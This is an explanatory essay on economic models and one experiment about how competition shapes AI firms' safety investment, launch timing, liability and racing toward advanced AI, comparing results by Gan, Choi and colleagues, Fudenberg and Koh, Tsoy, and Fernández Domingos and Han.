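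In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few developers, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting computing power could increase the risk. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, the model predicts that its competitors should slow down too.

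Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such restraint might achieve. In his model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, getting from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three to the share that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. When only one developer slows down to that share, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

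Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not findings. He attributes most of the haste to the contest for the prize, which explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. This share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. The result also depends partly on how strong he assumed the contest to be, because he set its strength so that the developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

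Rules requiring safety work have less effect in Gan's model than rules limiting speed. Requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model developers gain as much from speeding up as before.

Adopters are usually in a different position. The first clinic to use an AI agent does not win the whole market, and its mistakes rarely ruin its rivals.

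### Launching too early or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers whose products may be unsafe. Each can launch now, or test first and then decide whether to launch. Launching reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that launches first with a safe product keeps more than half the market even if its rival launches later.

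In an example that fits the model, a safe product earns £100 million from the whole market in each period, and an unsafe one costs the firm £100 million in liability. Each product has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that launches alone without testing expects to lose £4 million in the first period. If two firms launch without testing, they share the market and expect to lose £2 million each. A test would reveal any fault, so two firms acting together would both test first.

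If the two products' risks are moderately correlated, there is a 36 percent chance that both prove safe. A first mover that keeps 70 percent of the market instead of 50 would then gain an extra £20 million, so the expected later gain from going first is £7.1 million. This is more than the £4 million loss, so both firms launch untested.

| First mover's share of the later market | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
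|---|---|---|
| 55% | £1.8 million | Both test |
| 60% | £3.6 million | Each launches untested if it expects the other to |
| 70% | £7.1 million | Both launch untested |

With a 60 percent share, the gain is smaller than the loss from launching alone but larger than the loss when both launch. Neither firm would then launch alone, but fear of missing out can lead both to race.

A race is more likely when firms use similar technology. Many AI products depend on the same few underlying models, so they may all be safe or all be unsafe. If the two products in the example were certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both were safe would rise to 48 percent. A 60 percent share would then be worth £4.8 million, enough to make both firms launch untested products.

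But firms with similar technology can also wait too long. If tests are unreliable, a firm may learn most about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm then wants the other to go first, and fewer launch than would maximise the two firms' combined earnings. Hospitals that buy the same AI agent might do the same, each waiting to see how it works elsewhere. Unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn little from waiting if nobody goes first.

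Choi and colleagues also work out how much a firm should pay for harm:

L = D / (1 + C)

L is the firm's liability, D is the total harm, and C is how much consumers gain for each £1 of the firm's profit. If consumers gain £3 for each £1 of profit and an unsafe product does £400 million of harm, the firm should pay £100 million. The firm receives only a quarter of the benefit from a safe product, so paying for all the harm would make it too cautious.

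This formula gives the right incentives to a monopolist and to two firms that decide together. Competing firms facing the same liability could still launch early to get ahead of each other. Choi and colleagues therefore think direct regulation may be necessary. Their model assumes that withdrawing a product stops the harm, which is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for a catastrophe.

### When rivals hold back

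Developers do not always race in these models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than developers can advance AI capabilities. A disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits becomes possible only once the most capable AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

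If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, firms that are level with each other pause near the threshold and then advance only as fast as safety research does. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Starting from the threshold, both firms earn more by pacing themselves than by racing if:

h > (1 − g) × m

Here h is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, averaged in a particular way, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and m is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits grow by 4 percent a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the risk has to exceed 2 percent a year for the firms to earn more by pacing than by racing. At 1.5 percent a year, they would earn more by racing, even though racing would bring a 14 percent chance of disaster within ten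 years. The firms in this calculation count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account.

Firms that are already far beyond the threshold race instead of pausing. If safety research moves at half the speed of AI development, firms that are one year of full-speed progress ahead have to pause for two years before it catches up, and firms that are three years ahead have to pause for six. Pausing is therefore much more attractive to firms that start pausing early.

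The danger deters these firms, unlike those in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because their own speed affects the risk and their rival responds to what they do. Secrecy weakens this restraint because a firm that develops AI internally can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. Anthropic announced its six-week delay publicly, but rivals cannot easily see how fast its internal research is moving. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the developers.

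### Competition between firms that pay for failures

Firms that adopt AI may invest more in safety because they compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that use it. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lead to fines or damage the agencies' reputations.

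Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose two travel agencies offer similar holidays and each earns £1 million in profit. Each sale costs them half the highest price anyone would pay. One agency trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes, which cuts its cost per sale by 10 percent. If the holidays are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formula implies that the agency's profit rises by about £360,000 and its rival's falls by about £130,000. The industry gains only about £230,000, but the agency would spend up to £360,000 on the training because it ignores its rival's loss.

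Firms may still invest too little for society. If an accident hurts someone who never complains, it costs the agency nothing and gives it no reason to invest. Tsoy's model also covers frequent, smaller failures and excludes catastrophes. It leaves out judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for the accidents they cause.

The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every firm that uses the model but the fees do not fully compensate the provider. Careful clinics could therefore all depend on a model with too little safety training. Each can add its own, using data that Tsoy assumes suits its work better than the provider's, but it then pays for training that helps only itself.

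In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms raises investment in the AI model. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules could backfire, which Tsoy attributes to its simpler treatment of costs and competition. A very strict standard reduces profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### An experiment with human players

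The models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

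A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
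| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn the equivalent of £1.18. A player who chose Unsafe once would win the race. Even in the 90 percent group, that player would face only a 10 percent risk of losing everything and would earn £1.99 on average.

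Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a weaker link. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players took risks throughout.

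Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was estimated to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

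Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI company's mistakes can harm people who had no part in the decision. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits.

### The assumptions that change the result

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from three assumptions. These are who pays for harm, whether others can see how safe a firm is, and how much a firm gains by being first. A simple rule combines them. A firm that cares only about profit tests its AI before launch if:

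harm it would pay for + profit from safety-conscious customers > cost of the test + profit lost by launching later

Suppose a test costs £1 million and prevents £4 million of expected harm.

| Share of harm the firm pays | Profit from safety-conscious customers | Profit lost by launching later | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0 | £0 | No (0.4 < 1) |
| 50% | £0 | £0 | Yes (2 > 1) |
| 50% | £0 | £2 million | No (2 < 3) |
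| 50% | £1.5 million | £2 million | Yes (3.5 > 3) |

Tsoy's adopters invest heavily in safety and Acemoglu and Lensman's adopt too early, mainly because the two models differ in who bears the harm. A start-up with too few assets to pay damages, or a pension adviser whose mistakes take 20 years to appear, is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's firms, while a travel agency whose customers complain the same day is closer to Tsoy's.

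Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, which is hard for a patient choosing an online clinic. What firms can see of their rivals also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers hold back because each would soon notice if the other sped up. But participants in the experiment saw every move their rivals made and often followed an Unsafe choice with one of their own. Letting firms see each other's choices may therefore spread carelessness as well as caution, unless firms have another way to respond to a careless rival or regulators can step in.

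Most adopters probably gain less from being first than developers racing to build AGI do. A bank that spends three months on a safety review can usually recover from the delay, even if its rivals are growing quickly. Being first matters more when customers find it hard to switch. Choi and colleagues point out that AI agents learn their users' preferences and habits, and that users lose this personalisation if they change provider. Someone who has used the same AI financial adviser for a year may stay with it even after a safer one becomes available, whereas a patient who needs a single prescription can easily try another clinic.
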